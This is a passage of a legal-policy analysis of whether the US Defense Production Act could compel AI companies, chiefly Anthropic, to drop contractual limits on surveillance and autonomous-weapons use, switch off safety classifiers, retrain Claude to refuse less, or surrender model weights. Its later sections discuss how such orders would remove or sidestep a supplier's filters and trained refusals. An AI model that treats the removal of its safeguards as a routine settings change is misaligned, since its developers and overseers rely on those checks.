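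If Commerce removed the ground for refusing orders for products a company does not supply, the company would lose its defense under the regulation. It could still argue that section 101(a) itself does not let the government demand a product the company has never made, because Commerce cannot use a regulation to give itself more power than Congress gave the President. Rozenshtein treats this ground as partial support for reading the act narrowly, so that it covers only products a company already makes. The government could reply that the condition attached to the ground shows that Commerce expected to override it sometimes. This reply is fairly weak, because the same condition applies to all the grounds and is little evidence of what Commerce thought about any one of them.

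## Compelled contracts, allocation and products a company does not make

Section 101(a) sets the outer limit on what Commerce can direct. Besides priority, it contains two stronger powers, compelled acceptance of contracts and allocation. Their scope matters most when the government wants something a company has never sold.

### Two powers in one sentence

Section 101(a), which FindLaw reprints as section 4511 of title 50, first sets out the priority power. It then allows the President, "for the purpose of assuring such priority", to require acceptance and performance of contracts by "any person he finds to be capable of their performance". The allocation power is listed separately and does not depend on any contract.

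Suppose hospitals are running out of masks. Under compelled acceptance, the health department buys a million masks from a manufacturer, which has to accept the order. Baker says the act doesn't require a company to accept less than fair market value, though he finds it unclear how anyone would set that value in an emergency. Under allocation, the government need not buy anything. It could tell the manufacturer to send half its output to hospitals in one state, and the hospitals would pay for the masks.

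The same difference applies to hosted AI. The Pentagon could use compelled acceptance to become a customer of a company that does not want military work. It could use allocation to make a cloud provider reserve computing capacity for a group of defense contractors, who would pay for it themselves.

The wording of the allocation power contains very few limits. Baker calls it "broad, if not breathtaking", and suggests that this may have made presidents hesitant to use the power. He recommends that officials ask the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel what the words mean, and that Congress add guidance.

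In metals rationing, an obvious condition is that a manufacturer use its share of aluminum only for an approved product. That condition binds the company that receives the metal. The text does not rule out a condition that binds the supplier, such as one fixing the terms on which it must sell, but this is a less obvious use of the word "condition."

Conditions probably cannot override other laws. Baker asks whether an order could, for example, excuse a plant from workplace safety rules, because in 2020 President Trump invoked the act to press meatpacking companies to stay open. When Congress wants a power to override other laws, it usually writes that the power applies "notwithstanding any other law", and section 101(a) has no such phrase. The government might still argue that an emergency power overrides other law by its nature.

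### From aluminum to ventilators

The allocation power grew out of the controlled materials programs of the Second World War, in which the government managed the distribution of critical materials to get as many war goods as possible. Baker found that the government almost never used the power between the Korean War, when it rationed metals, and 2021, except to designate in advance civilian aircraft that the military could call on.

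The pandemic revived interest in both powers. Executive Order 13909 of 18 March 2020 gave the Secretary of Health and Human Services the Title I powers over all health and medical resources needed against COVID-19, according to Neenan and Nicastro. In April, President Trump invoked the act for ventilators and protective equipment, "ostensibly to compel businesses" to make them, as Baker puts it. Another order authorized officials to use every available power under the act to get N95 masks from 3M.

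General Motors and Ford did not ordinarily make ventilators, and began making them by partnering with companies that did. The carmakers are a weak precedent for forcing an unwilling company into a new line of business, because their partners had the necessary knowledge and, by Baker's account, officials settled such questions case by case. A closer precedent may be Agent Orange, a herbicide that chemical companies made for the military under the act in the 1960s.

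Later in the pandemic, the government relied mostly on its power to prioritize contracts. In the second half of 2020, the Trump administration used it eighteen times to channel raw materials to vaccines and treatments. The Biden administration prioritized supply contracts so that Merck could help make Johnson & Johnson's vaccine. Baker calls this "soft" allocation, because the government steered materials by choosing which contracts came first.

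An official who uses rated orders to steer vaccine ingredients gets much the same result as an allocation order would. This may explain why Neenan and Nicastro's account differs from Rozenshtein's on whether any allocation took place.

Commerce used the allocation power in August 2026, when it issued an order on tungsten scrap and shredded batteries. That weakens one of the legal challenges Baker predicted, that the authority had lapsed through long disuse. But an export restriction on scrap is limited evidence of what conditions a government may attach to a service.

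### When the President must find a shortage

Section 101(b) limits both powers only when the President uses them "to control the general distribution of any material in the civilian market." He must first find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to the national defense. He must also find that the government cannot otherwise meet its defense needs without disrupting the civilian market badly enough to cause appreciable hardship. Presidents Trump and Biden both made these findings for resources needed against COVID-19.

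The Congressional Research Service summarizes the limit more broadly, saying that the President may not use any Title I authority unless he makes the findings. If that were right, any company that received a rated order could ask to see the finding of scarcity.

The statute's text is a better guide. Congress wrote a broader limit when it wanted one, in Section 101(c) on energy supplies. That subsection requires a finding of scarcity before the government uses it either "to require priority performance of contracts or orders" or to control the distribution of "materials, services, and facilities". Section 101(b) mentions neither priority performance nor services. In practice, the Defense Department places rated orders routinely, and nobody supposes that the President finds a shortage before each one. Commerce also appears to read Section 101(b) as not limiting rated orders, because its rules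 cover control of a material's general distribution in a separate section among the allocation rules.

The Pentagon could probably have ordered Claude without finding that anything was scarce, because buying a model for its own analysts does not control distribution in the civilian market, and hosted access is a service rather than a material.

Read literally, though, section 101(b) only partly protects civilian computer users. Chips are materials, so the President would need both findings before rationing the nation's AI chips. Computing time is a service, so he could apparently make data centers give half their hours to defense work without making either finding. A cloud company could argue that rationing computing time is just another way to ration chips, but it would be asking a court to add "services" to a limit that Congress wrote without that word.

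### Can software be scarce?

If the government treated a file of model weights as a material and wanted to control its distribution to civilian buyers, it would have to make the required findings. That would be hard. Aluminum used in a bomber is no longer available for saucepans, whereas an agency that copies a weights file leaves the company and its customers with what they had before.

The second finding is harder to make for software because it requires that meeting the government's needs would otherwise disrupt civilian supply, and making another copy of a file does not disrupt it.

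The findings make more sense as a test for shortages that rationing can relieve, and rationing copies of a file does not relieve a shortage. The government could argue that a leading model is commercially scarce, because few companies can build one and they may all refuse to hand over the weights. But this shortage would exist only because the owners will not sell. If that were enough, any trade secret would become scarce once its owner refused to sell it.

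Computing capacity can be scarce in the ordinary sense, depending on how much is idle and how much the government wants. In the earlier example of a company with 1,000 servers, an order for 250 left commercial customers with 150 fewer, and the company could not copy servers to make up the difference. An order for 80 would have fit within the idle servers without taking capacity from anyone. Baker names cloud storage, computing capacity and electricity as things the government might want to allocate in a national security crisis. He also suggests that the government might secure a supply of general-purpose chips as companies turn to chips designed for particular products.

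A hosted model's weights are not scarce, but every answer uses computing time, which may be. Government lawyers who needed a finding of scarcity would therefore have a stronger case if they asked for computing capacity rather than the model. A finding that capacity is scarce would support an order for more of the service the company already sells, but not an order for a different model.

### Making what a company does not sell

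Section 101(a) of the Defense Production Act may not let the government force a company into a new contract. Baker points out that the section refers to performance "under contracts or orders", and that "under" may imply a contract that already exists. The section's later words about acceptance could then cover only new orders within existing contracts.

This reading is possible but strained. "Acceptance" most naturally means agreeing to something new, and Commerce's rules treat it that way. Executive Order 13603 delegates the power to require acceptance, and the federal procurement rules in *Priorities and Allocations* describe a power to require "preferential acceptance and performance". The objection would not have helped Anthropic much anyway, because the company already had a contract with the Pentagon.

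Whether the government can require a company to make a new product is a harder question. The broad reading, that it can, relies on the word "capable". On this reading, a carmaker with engineers and assembly lines may be capable of making ventilators even if it has never made one, and Congress left the President to determine which companies are capable. Baker writes that the websites of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) and the Department of Homeland Security "seem to take the view" that companies must accept contracts even for products they do not ordinarily make. Rozenshtein reports, without the "seem", that the agencies have taken this view. Baker's cautious wording is better because he was inferring a legal position from public web pages.

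Baker argues that if the act is meant to require companies to accept orders for products they do not make, "it ought to be clearly stated in the law", along with rules on liability and risk for those companies. He thinks lawyers can read both the statute and the regulations either way, and that Congress should settle the question before an emergency, because a lawsuit during one would cause delay. Rozenshtein goes further and says the text does not support the agencies' view.

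The phrase "for the purpose of assuring such priority" best supports the narrow reading. On this view, the government may compel a company to accept its order only to put that order ahead of others in a queue, and a carmaker has no queue for ventilators. The government can reply that the act gives its order priority over "any other contract or order", including orders for different products, so General Motors could build ventilators first and trucks afterwards. This is a good answer to the point about queues, but it would let the President use a rule about the order of a company's work to decide what work the company does.

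Even on the broad reading, the word "capable" sets some limit. A small web-hosting firm has computers and programmers, but it could not deliver a leading AI model in 90 days. The limit protects a large software company much less than it protects a steel mill. A steel mill cannot make vaccines, but a large team of programmers can write most kinds of software given enough time. If capability were the only test, a big software company could refuse very few orders.

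It can also be hard to say when a product is new. Imagine a company that sells a program for transcribing English speech. The Pentagon might order:

- the same program for 50,000 more users;
- a version that transcribes Korean;
- a program that identifies submarines from underwater sound.

The first order is for the company's existing product. The last is for a new product, even if the company could reuse much of its code. The Korean version could be either. If the company already sells the program in nine languages, adding a tenth looks like ordinary work, but if it has only ever worked in English, adding Korean might require new data, new staff and months of training. The act has no test for such cases. Commerce's rules let a company refuse an order for a product it does not supply, but they don't settle whether the Korean version is such a product.

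Courts would give the government's reading of the statute less weight than they once did. Under a 1984 decision known as *Chevron*, they usually accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in 2024, so a judge would now decide independently what "acceptance" and "capable" mean. This change does not apply in the same way to the President's judgment that an order is necessary for national defense, because Congress expressly gave that judgment to him.

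### The tariff ruling and the major questions doctrine

Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect clear words from Congress before they read a law as granting power of vast economic or political significance. In a scenario from NDU Press (2025), the US National Defense University's publisher, large defense contractors use the doctrine to challenge a DPA mobilization in court. Their suits survive the government's first attempts to have them dismissed and delay the mobilization.

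The most recent major case on the doctrine is *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided on 20 February 2026, four days before Hegseth's meeting with Amodei. The case concerned the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law that lets the President "regulate" imports, among other things, after declaring an emergency over a foreign threat. President Trump had used it to impose tariffs on goods from almost every trading partner. The Court held, six to three, that the law does not authorize tariffs.

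Of the six justices in the majority, only Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett relied on the major questions doctrine. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought it unnecessary, because the ordinary meaning and context of "regulate" already excluded taxes. Justice Kavanaugh, who dissented with Justices Thomas and Alito, thought that the law clearly authorized tariffs and that the doctrine did not apply to this kind of foreign affairs case anyway. Rozenshtein says that the Court used the doctrine to strike down the core of the tariffs, but only half the majority did so. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026) points out that the part of Roberts's opinion applying the doctrine is not binding precedent. The doctrine is still well established, since majorities had applied it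 in earlier cases, including one on the cancellation of student loans.

Roberts considered how vague the law's wording was, how much was at stake, whether any earlier President had used the law this way, and whether the power was central to Congress's own responsibilities. Some of these points would support a company resisting an order for a new product, while others would weaken its case.

The low cost of an order would favor the government. In the tariff case, Roberts cited the administration's claims that the tariffs would cut the deficit by $4 trillion, and compared that figure with the $430 billion at stake over student loans. An order for one company to make one software product would cost almost nothing by comparison. The company would answer that the court should consider the power claimed rather than one use of it. If the President may order any company to make anything he finds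 it capable of making, the power covers most of the economy. This answer has some force because Roberts also considered the breadth of the claimed power in the tariff case.

Roberts found it telling that no President had used IEEPA to impose tariffs in the law's half century. The government has a stronger record under the DPA, which it has used to compel production since the 1950s. But there is no well-known case in which a court upheld an order requiring an unwilling company to supply a product it had never sold.

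The government's best argument is that Congress wrote the DPA to give the President command over production, making it what Rozenshtein calls "an explicit economic-direction statute". The DPA expressly mentions requiring companies to accept contracts, whereas IEEPA never mentions tariffs. A part of Roberts's opinion joined by all six justices in the majority also helps the government. In 1976, the Court had allowed import license fees under an earlier trade law. Roberts's opinion distinguished IEEPA from that law partly because the earlier law let the President take such action "as he deems necessary". The DPA's allocation power has very similar wording.

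But the trade law also mentioned duties by name, while the DPA does not mention requiring a company to create a new product. The DPA's text clearly allows some compulsion but does not specify how much. Rozenshtein seems right to conclude that an order becomes harder to defend the further it goes beyond priority access to products the company already has.

The government could not avoid the doctrine just by calling the DPA an emergency law, because Roberts rejected an exception for emergencies, quoting an earlier justice's remark that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". He also rejected an exception for foreign affairs, but his reasoning was specific to tariffs, which the Constitution leaves to Congress in peacetime. Buying equipment for the armed forces is closer to the President's own duties, and Roberts left open how the doctrine applies to other powers. The three dissenters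 would probably give the President even more latitude. An AI company's case under the doctrine is therefore less promising than the tariff challengers' was.

The company might do better with Kagan's method. "Allocate" ordinarily means "distribute", and nobody can distribute a product that does not exist. A court could reject an order for a new product on that ground without mentioning the major questions doctrine. The government would answer that the act also covers services and facilities, so it could allocate the programmers' working time and the company's computers to the new project. That argument stretches a rationing power into a power to run the company's development work, the sort of expansion that would make Roberts's group look for clearer statutory language.

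### Youngstown and the President's own powers

If section 101(a) does not authorize an order, the government might claim that the President can issue it anyway as commander in chief. *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, decided during the Korean War, makes that claim very difficult to defend. In April 1952, with steelworkers about to strike, President Truman ordered his Secretary of Commerce to take over most of the country's steel mills to keep weapons production going. The Supreme Court ruled six to three that he had no power to do so.

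The DPA was already in force, and Title II then allowed the government to requisition property, but the administration considered that procedure too slow and had not used it. Truman relied instead on his constitutional powers. The majority held that these did not let him seize private businesses at home, even in wartime, without authority from Congress.

Courts now usually analyze such cases using Justice Jackson's separate opinion in *Youngstown*. He wrote that a President's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the President acts against the will of Congress. A rated order that fits section 101(a) therefore has the strongest legal basis, because Congress has authorized it. If an order does not fit the section, *Youngstown* makes it hard for the government to defend it by citing military need.

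An order to hand over model weights could be the hardest to defend, because Congress later let the requisition power expire and a court might treat that as a decision to withhold it. The government would argue that a compelled contract is much milder than Truman's seizure of the steel mills, since the company keeps control of its business and gets paid. That distinction is fair for hosted access but less convincing if the company has to give up a copy of its most valuable asset.

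### What the House bill would change

The *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (H.R. 7688) would rewrite parts of Title I and extend the Defense Production Act to 30 September 2031. Representative Warren Davidson and four other members introduced it on 25 February, the day after Hegseth's meeting with Amodei. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41 to 0 on 15 April. The Senate still had no companion bill in mid-August, according to the Congressional Research Service.

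The Congressional Research Service describes the bill as requiring an emergency or natural disaster for all of Title I. In the bill's text, however, this condition is in section 101(b), so it applies only when the government controls the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. The same is true of a new one-year time limit, though the President could report to Congress and then extend it by up to 180 days. Read literally, neither change would affect an order requiring an AI company to supply the Pentagon.

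Even where the emergency condition applied, it might not restrain a President much. Roberts noted in the tariff case that dozens of IEEPA emergencies are still in force, the oldest declared over the Iranian hostage crisis more than four decades ago. The bill requires the government to use the powers to address the emergency in question, so an old emergency about Iran could not justify rationing chips for an unrelated purpose, but a President could declare a new emergency.

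Two smaller changes could matter more to software companies. The bill would delete "or appropriate" from section 101(a), so an order would qualify only if the President considered it necessary for national defense. This would help a company a little if the Pentagon could easily buy a similar model elsewhere, though the President would still decide. The bill would also let departments waive or revise their rules to speed up the procurement of critical technologies. If AI counted as one, Commerce might try to waive suppliers' grounds for refusal across AI orders in general, instead of overriding them one order at a time. A company could object that the clause is about speed and does not widen what the government may demand.

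The bill would leave the phrases "capable of their performance" and "upon such conditions" unchanged. It would therefore not provide the clear statement Baker asked for on whether the government can make a company produce something it does not sell.

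## Orders to supply software without limits on its use

Hegseth seems to have threatened to make Anthropic drop its two contractual restrictions, but not change the model. Anthropic's head of policy described the threat that way in an undisputed account of the February meeting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which in August found the supply-chain-risk designation unlawful. The Associated Press' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026) reported that officials were also considering making Anthropic adapt the model, which would be a much larger demand. Even the smaller demand raises the difficult question of whether limits on use are only terms on which a company sells its software or part of what it sells.

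### The same model on different terms

The government's best argument is that it is hard to call the restrictions a component of the product, because the product would work the same way without them. The model would have the same weights and capabilities before and after the order. The district court called the usage policy for the Pentagon's work "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the policy and could not directly see how the department used Claude.

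An order that changes only the terms of supply avoids the question of whether the government can make a company produce something new. The government can rely on the words "upon such conditions" in the allocation power and name "any lawful use" as the condition. Commerce's rules, in eCFR's *Allocation Actions*, provide a suitable type of order, the directive, which requires a company "to take or refrain from taking certain actions". A directive might require Anthropic to supply Claude to the Pentagon until 31 December and not enforce two clauses of its usage policy during that time.

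The government would also argue that a use limit differs from a price or a delivery date because it restricts what the buyer does afterwards. *Pentagon's Anthropic Request Is Simple, Common-Sense* (Salcedo, 2026) quotes a Pentagon spokesman as saying that the department would not let any company "dictate the terms" of its operational decisions. The government would therefore read "terms of sale or payment", the phrase in Commerce's rule on refusing rated orders, as covering prices, delivery and warranties but not the customer's later conduct.

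### A service that no customer gets without limits

Anthropic would answer that a customer of a hosted model buys the right to have the model do certain kinds of work, not the weights, and that the limits define that right. An insurer that sells house insurance without flood cover does not supply flood insurance, even though its staff could process flood claims. On this view, Claude without the two limits is a service that Anthropic offers to nobody, so the company could reject a rated order for it as "a service not performed".

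The usage policy gives this argument some support. Users agree not to use Claude for "applications for which Claude has not been developed or is not ready", which reads like a description of what the product is fit for. In a January email to the Pentagon, Amodei likewise attributed the proposed limits to the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". But Anthropic also said that dropping the limits would contradict its "deeply held values", and a court can learn little about the product from a limit based on values. The argument from fitness is stronger for autonomous weapons than for surveillance, though Anthropic did warn that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended.

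If a court decided that the limits were only terms, the company would have a second defense, that the Pentagon was refusing its regular terms of sale. Ordinary procurement practice supports this defense. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, explains in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) that contractors routinely restrict the government's use of their products. When an agency buys commercial software under the usual rules, the vendor's terms are the starting point, and the vendor need not give the government broader rights than other customers get. Anthropic's standard terms for government buyers require compliance with its usage policy. But the company's July 2025 agreement with the Pentagon was an "other transaction", a flexible kind of agreement exempt from those procurement rules,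 so its terms were whatever the two sides negotiated.

The two defenses describe the same limits in opposite ways, but this does not hurt the company much. A litigant can argue in the alternative, and under Commerce's default rules one good ground for refusal is enough. To defeat both defenses, the government would need to persuade a court that the limits are too separate from the software to be part of the product, yet also fall outside "terms of sale." Otherwise it would need Commerce to override the grounds for refusal.

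### Bullock, Rozenshtein and Commerce's own rules

Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, thought that the Pentagon's order could arguably fall under either ground for refusal, but that this argument "isn't a slam dunk". He also found it "far from clear" that the government's alternative, the allocation power, authorizes such an order, even though that power is broad. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced Bullock's post in *Anthropic and the Department of War* (2026).

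Rozenshtein reports Bullock as saying that neither side's argument is certain to win, which is a fair summary. Rozenshtein leans more towards the government, because he thinks the broad allocation language "arguably tilts" its way. But Joel Dodge, a lawyer at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, told the Associated Press that the government had never used the act to dictate a company's terms of service, and that he did not expect it to win if it tried.

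Rozenshtein's reading of the statute is persuasive, but Commerce's current regulation gives the government much less room. Under the rules in the eCFR, Commerce uses allocation orders only when supply is too short to meet defense needs through priority orders, or when priority orders would severely disrupt the civilian economy for a long time. Neither condition describes the Pentagon's problem in February, since it already had Claude but lacked permission for two uses. Hegseth told Anthropic in the same meeting where he made the threat that the department "had many other vendors to choose from".

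The government might reply that there was a shortage of leading models cleared for classified work and free of vendors' limits. That argument is weaker now than it was in February. By 1 May, several large technology companies had agreed to "any lawful use" as the Pentagon expanded its classified networks, according to a New York Times report reproduced in Currier (2026), *Pentagon Makes Deals With A.I. Companies to Expand Classified Work*.

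Two other parts of the allocation rules help Anthropic. Commerce must distribute allocation orders equitably among suppliers of the allocated item, which is hard to reconcile with an order aimed at one company's contract. A supplier that receives an allocation order also may not impose terms that differ from its earlier ones. This rule is meant to stop suppliers from punishing the customers an order favors, but it is written on the assumption that the old terms still apply, and Anthropic's old terms included both limits.

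Commerce could amend these rules, but courts will generally hold the department to them until it does. Anthropic would therefore have the better case under the current regulation, even if the government has the better reading of the statute.

### A crane, a satellite network and a mapping program

Three more familiar kinds of contract help to show where a product ends and its terms begin.

Suppose a company leases out a crane under a lease that forbids lifting people, and army engineers want to use it to lower soldiers onto a damaged bridge. Deleting the clause looks like a change of terms, because the crane stays the same and the company need not do anything new. But if the clause is there because the crane lacks the right brakes, the army still won't have a crane that can lower people safely. Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons is similarly about reliability, and an order could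 remove the prohibition without making Claude any more reliable.

A satellite company might sell internet service everywhere except one region. If its satellites already cover the region and it blocks customers' terminals there, it can lift the limit by changing a setting. If it has no capacity there, the government would be ordering a service that does not exist. Even in the first case, the order would make the company, unlike the crane's owner, take part in the use it objects to, because every message from the region would pass through its equipment.

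The third company sells a mapping program under a license that forbids military use. An agency has downloaded the program for flood relief and now wants to plan air strikes with it. The government's case is strongest here because the code is identical for both uses and the vendor has no work to do. The vendor can still point out that software companies often sell the same code under student and business licenses at different prices and treat these as different products. When copying costs almost nothing, permission is most of what the customer pays for. If the vendor already sells a license that allows military use, the agency can order that one. Otherwise, the vendor can say that the agency wants a product it does not supply.

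When Anthropic runs Claude on computers it owns or rents, Claude resembles the satellite service, because each forbidden request would use the company's own computing capacity. On a classified network that Anthropic cannot see into, Claude is more like the crane or the mapping program. In either setting, Anthropic could drop its limits without building anything, which favors the government's view that the limits are terms. The satellite comparison gives a court reason to hesitate before treating them as mere formalities, since a term can also determine what work the supplier does.

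### Different terms for different customers

By January 2026, Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon's work was looser than its commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations, some intelligence collection and the analysis of foreign intelligence. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy* (2026), an entry in a database that tracks companies' terms, quotes a clause that lets Anthropic tailor its restrictions for certain government customers if it judges the remaining protections adequate. In its talks with the Pentagon, the company agreed to drop most of the restrictions that still applied to the department's work.

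The government could argue from this flexibility that limits which vary from customer to customer are not part of the product. That seems fair. It could also argue that such limits are not "regularly established", but this argument is weaker because the district court found that the Pentagon's version of the policy had contained the two disputed limits "at all times".

The variation also protects the company against a charge of discriminating among customers. If it did discriminate, it would lose the optional grounds for refusal under the rule reproduced in FEMA's *Mandatory Acceptance and Rejection Orders*. The Pentagon's terms were more permissive than an ordinary customer's, so the Pentagon would struggle to show that Anthropic had singled it out for worse treatment. The Pentagon would have a much stronger case if Anthropic had let, say, a private arms manufacturer put Claude in an autonomous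 weapon.

The rule most naturally refers to the terms of the supplier that receives the order, so other suppliers' terms matter less. OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" in its own Pentagon contract, but that does not make the term a competitor's regular practice.

### Limits the Pentagon had already accepted

The Pentagon's earlier agreement to the limits would probably not prevent it from using the DPA. Signing a contract does not ordinarily waive powers that Congress has granted to the President. The agreement is more useful to Anthropic as evidence that the government did not need the limits removed. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance with the limits in place. The government could answer that its needs had changed, and a court would be reluctant to second-guess the President on that.

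The existing agreement also complicates the order. Section 101(a) of the DPA covers the acceptance and performance of contracts but does not mention rewriting a signed one. Ordinary federal contracting rules give the government special authority to direct changes, as Tillipman (2026) explains in *Military AI Policy by Contract*. An other-transaction agreement is outside those rules, so the Pentagon might have that authority only if the parties had written it in. Without it, compelling a new contract would be safer for the government.

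A new contract with Anthropic might not be enough to remove the limits on the Pentagon's use of Claude. The Pentagon used Claude through other companies' platforms, such as Palantir's Maven Smart System, and those companies had agreed to the usage policy themselves. The government would also have to make Anthropic release them from the limits. Otherwise, they would break their own agreements whenever the Pentagon used Claude in ways the policy prohibits.

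### Using software without a license

Without invoking the DPA, the government can use some software in ways its license doesn't allow. Section 1498 of title 28 (*Patent and copyright cases*) covers government use of patented inventions and copyrighted works without the owner's permission. The owner may sue the United States in the Court of Federal Claims for "reasonable and entire compensation" but cannot get an injunction to stop the use. The section also covers contractors acting for the government with its authorization or consent. It shields them from direct infringement liability in the district courts, according to *Immunities and Defenses for Government Contractors*, a law firm's newsletter.

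The agency with the mapping program could therefore install it on a thousand more computers and pay later. If the extra copies infringed the vendor's copyright, the vendor would have three years to sue and could recover at least the minimum damages that copyright law sets. If using the program to plan air strikes broke a promise in the license but didn't infringe the copyright, the vendor would have to sue for breach of contract. In either case, the agency could keep running the program because it already has a copy.

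An agency that uses a hosted model has no copy to run. Section 1498 determines what an owner can recover after an unlicensed use, but it does not oblige a company to hand over a file or to answer requests on its own servers. If Anthropic closed an agency's account, the section would give the agency no right to have it reopened. An agency that sent Claude a forbidden request would not be copying the model, so there might be no infringement for the section to cover. The section also does not mention trade secrets, although secrecy provides much of the protection for the weights. It is unsettled whether copyright protects the weights, because a training process, rather than a human author, produces them.

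The case is harder if the weights are already on another contractor's computers in a classified network. The government might authorize that contractor to keep running the model after Anthropic withdrew its permission. If the weights were under copyright, section 1498 would arguably limit Anthropic's copyright claim to money from the United States. The government would still get no updates or technical help, and Anthropic might sue the contractor for breaking their agreement.

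### What an order would leave in place

If an order only deleted the two limits, Anthropic could comply and keep its existing monitoring, but it had very little on the Pentagon's version of Claude. A safeguard recorded risk scores for the prompts, but Anthropic could not see the scores, and the safeguard could not block anything. Even better monitoring would not find breaches of the limits, because the limits would no longer exist.

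Monitoring matters more when the supplier runs the model itself. OpenAI describes its Pentagon deployment as cloud-only and says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety systems, including classifiers that check how customers use the model. If an order removed only the limits in such a supplier's contract, its classifiers could still block the same requests. Tillipman asks which provision would prevail if OpenAI's systems blocked a lawful use, and the parts of the contract that OpenAI has published do not settle this. She thinks Hegseth's January memorandum, which calls for models "free from usage policy constraints", can reasonably be read to cover technical limits too. A DPA order that covered technical limits would require the supplier to change how it runs the service, but not necessarily the model's weights.

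The right to suspend service would lose much of its value, because surveillance and autonomous weapons would no longer break the contract and Anthropic could not cut off the Pentagon for either. Even a supplier with a good claim on some other ground might have to keep working. *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (Trope 2026) explains that the standard disputes clause in defense contracts requires a contractor to "proceed diligently" while a claim is pending. Other-transaction agreements need not contain that clause, but Anthropic could not switch Claude off on the classified networks anyway, as the government eventually conceded. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that if Anthropic told the military to stop using Claude, the administration would use "government powers" to keep Claude until the government had a replacement.

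The company could still decline further business when the order ended, and an allocation order must state an end date. But the government could follow one order with another. Google made a similar choice, though not under a DPA order, after more than 3,000 employees objected to Project Maven, a contract to identify objects in drone footage. It kept working on the project but did not seek follow-on contracts.

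An order that deleted only contractual limits would not change the model's weights, so Claude would still refuse what it had been trained to refuse. The Pentagon might then find that Claude declined a request that the contract now allowed. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had a similar problem in 2025, when it was using the commercial version of Claude instead of the one for government and the model declined some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the agency to fix the problem. Under the order, Anthropic would not have to train the Pentagon's model to refuse less, but it probably could not train it to refuse more, since it would then be supplying something different from what the government had ordered.

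## Orders to alter or retrain software

Changing what a model refuses to do, unlike changing what a contract forbids, requires altering the software. The government could ask a company to switch off a filter that runs beside the model, supply a more permissive variant that it already makes, or retrain the model. It could also take the weights and retrain the model itself. Generally, the more new work a demand requires, the more of Title I the government would need. The exception is handing over the weights, which takes almost no work but may be the hardest demand to justify.

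| Demand | New work | Existing product or new? | Power the government would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off a filter | A change of settings, and some testing | Existing if any customer already gets it, otherwise arguable | Priority if existing, otherwise an allocation condition or compelled acceptance |
| Supply an existing variant | Delivery only | Existing | Priority, plus compelled acceptance if the company refuses |
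| Retrain the model | Training and full testing | New in most cases | Compelled acceptance on its broad reading, or allocation of the company's services |
| Hand over the weights | Copying a file | The file exists, but the company does not sell it | Allocation of materials, on a strained reading |

### Filters and government variants

A filter is the easiest of these safety features to remove, because removing it doesn't change the model. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that look for harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, has none that can block a request, so an order to switch off filters would have given the Pentagon nothing new from Anthropic. Such an order would affect a supplier such as OpenAI, which kept its own classifiers.

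If a supplier already turns a filter off for one customer, the government can order the same configuration. A supplier that has never done so can argue that providing the unfiltered model is a service it does not perform. This argument is weaker than it would be against an order to retrain the model, because the same model already answers every request that the filter lets through.

Claude Gov is awkward for Anthropic. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened its lawsuit over the supply-chain-risk designation, describes Claude Gov as a "custom fine-tuned version" of Claude for classified networks. (Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model.) According to the complaint, Claude Gov is less likely to refuse requests involving classified documents, military operations or threat analysis. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security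 customers* also advertises that the models "refuse less when engaging with classified information".

Anthropic already supplies a model with fewer refusals, Claude Gov, so it cannot claim that it does not offer one. The government could order Claude Gov under the priority power, but on Anthropic's regular terms for that product, which include the two disputed limits.

The government might also cite Claude Gov to justify an order for an even more permissive model. Anthropic built the Claude Gov models using direct feedback from national security agencies. In its July 2025 agreement with the Pentagon, it also agreed to help develop uses for its models and eventually to design a prototype AI service for the department. Adapting models to the Pentagon's needs is thus arguably a service that Anthropic already performs. This is a good argument for ordering modest adjustments, such as a model that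 stops declining a certain type of intelligence report. It is less convincing for the uses in dispute, because a company that has adapted models for a client has not thereby offered to build one without basic safeguards.

### Retraining the model or taking the weights

Retraining would probably do little to help the Pentagon with surveillance, because Claude Gov can already analyze intelligence and the limit on surveilling Americans was contractual. Autonomous weapons differ because, according to the complaint, Anthropic has not trained or tested Claude for lethal autonomous warfare, and Claude cannot do it responsibly without human oversight. If the company only trained away any reluctance, the model would be more willing to select targets but no better at it.

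Building a model that selected them reliably would require solving open research problems, so Anthropic could answer that no company is yet "capable" of performing such a contract. It would also struggle to give an honest delivery date.

Even a smaller retraining job looks more like a new product than a software update does. Claude models cannot be updated like conventional software, according to evidence that the government did not rebut before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic has to train a new model that completely replaces the old one, and cloud providers and the Pentagon then test it before anyone uses it in operations. (The court's August ruling in Anthropic's favor was not the end of the dispute. A federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of the company in September, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s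 blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).)

The government could reply that AI companies often replace their models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in February 2026, the month of Hegseth's ultimatum, and customers presumably saw them as new versions of a familiar product. The reply has some force, so new weights alone do not settle whether a retrained model is a different product. But Anthropic decided what those versions would do. A version made to reverse something the company deliberately trained into its model is harder to describe as the next release of the same product.

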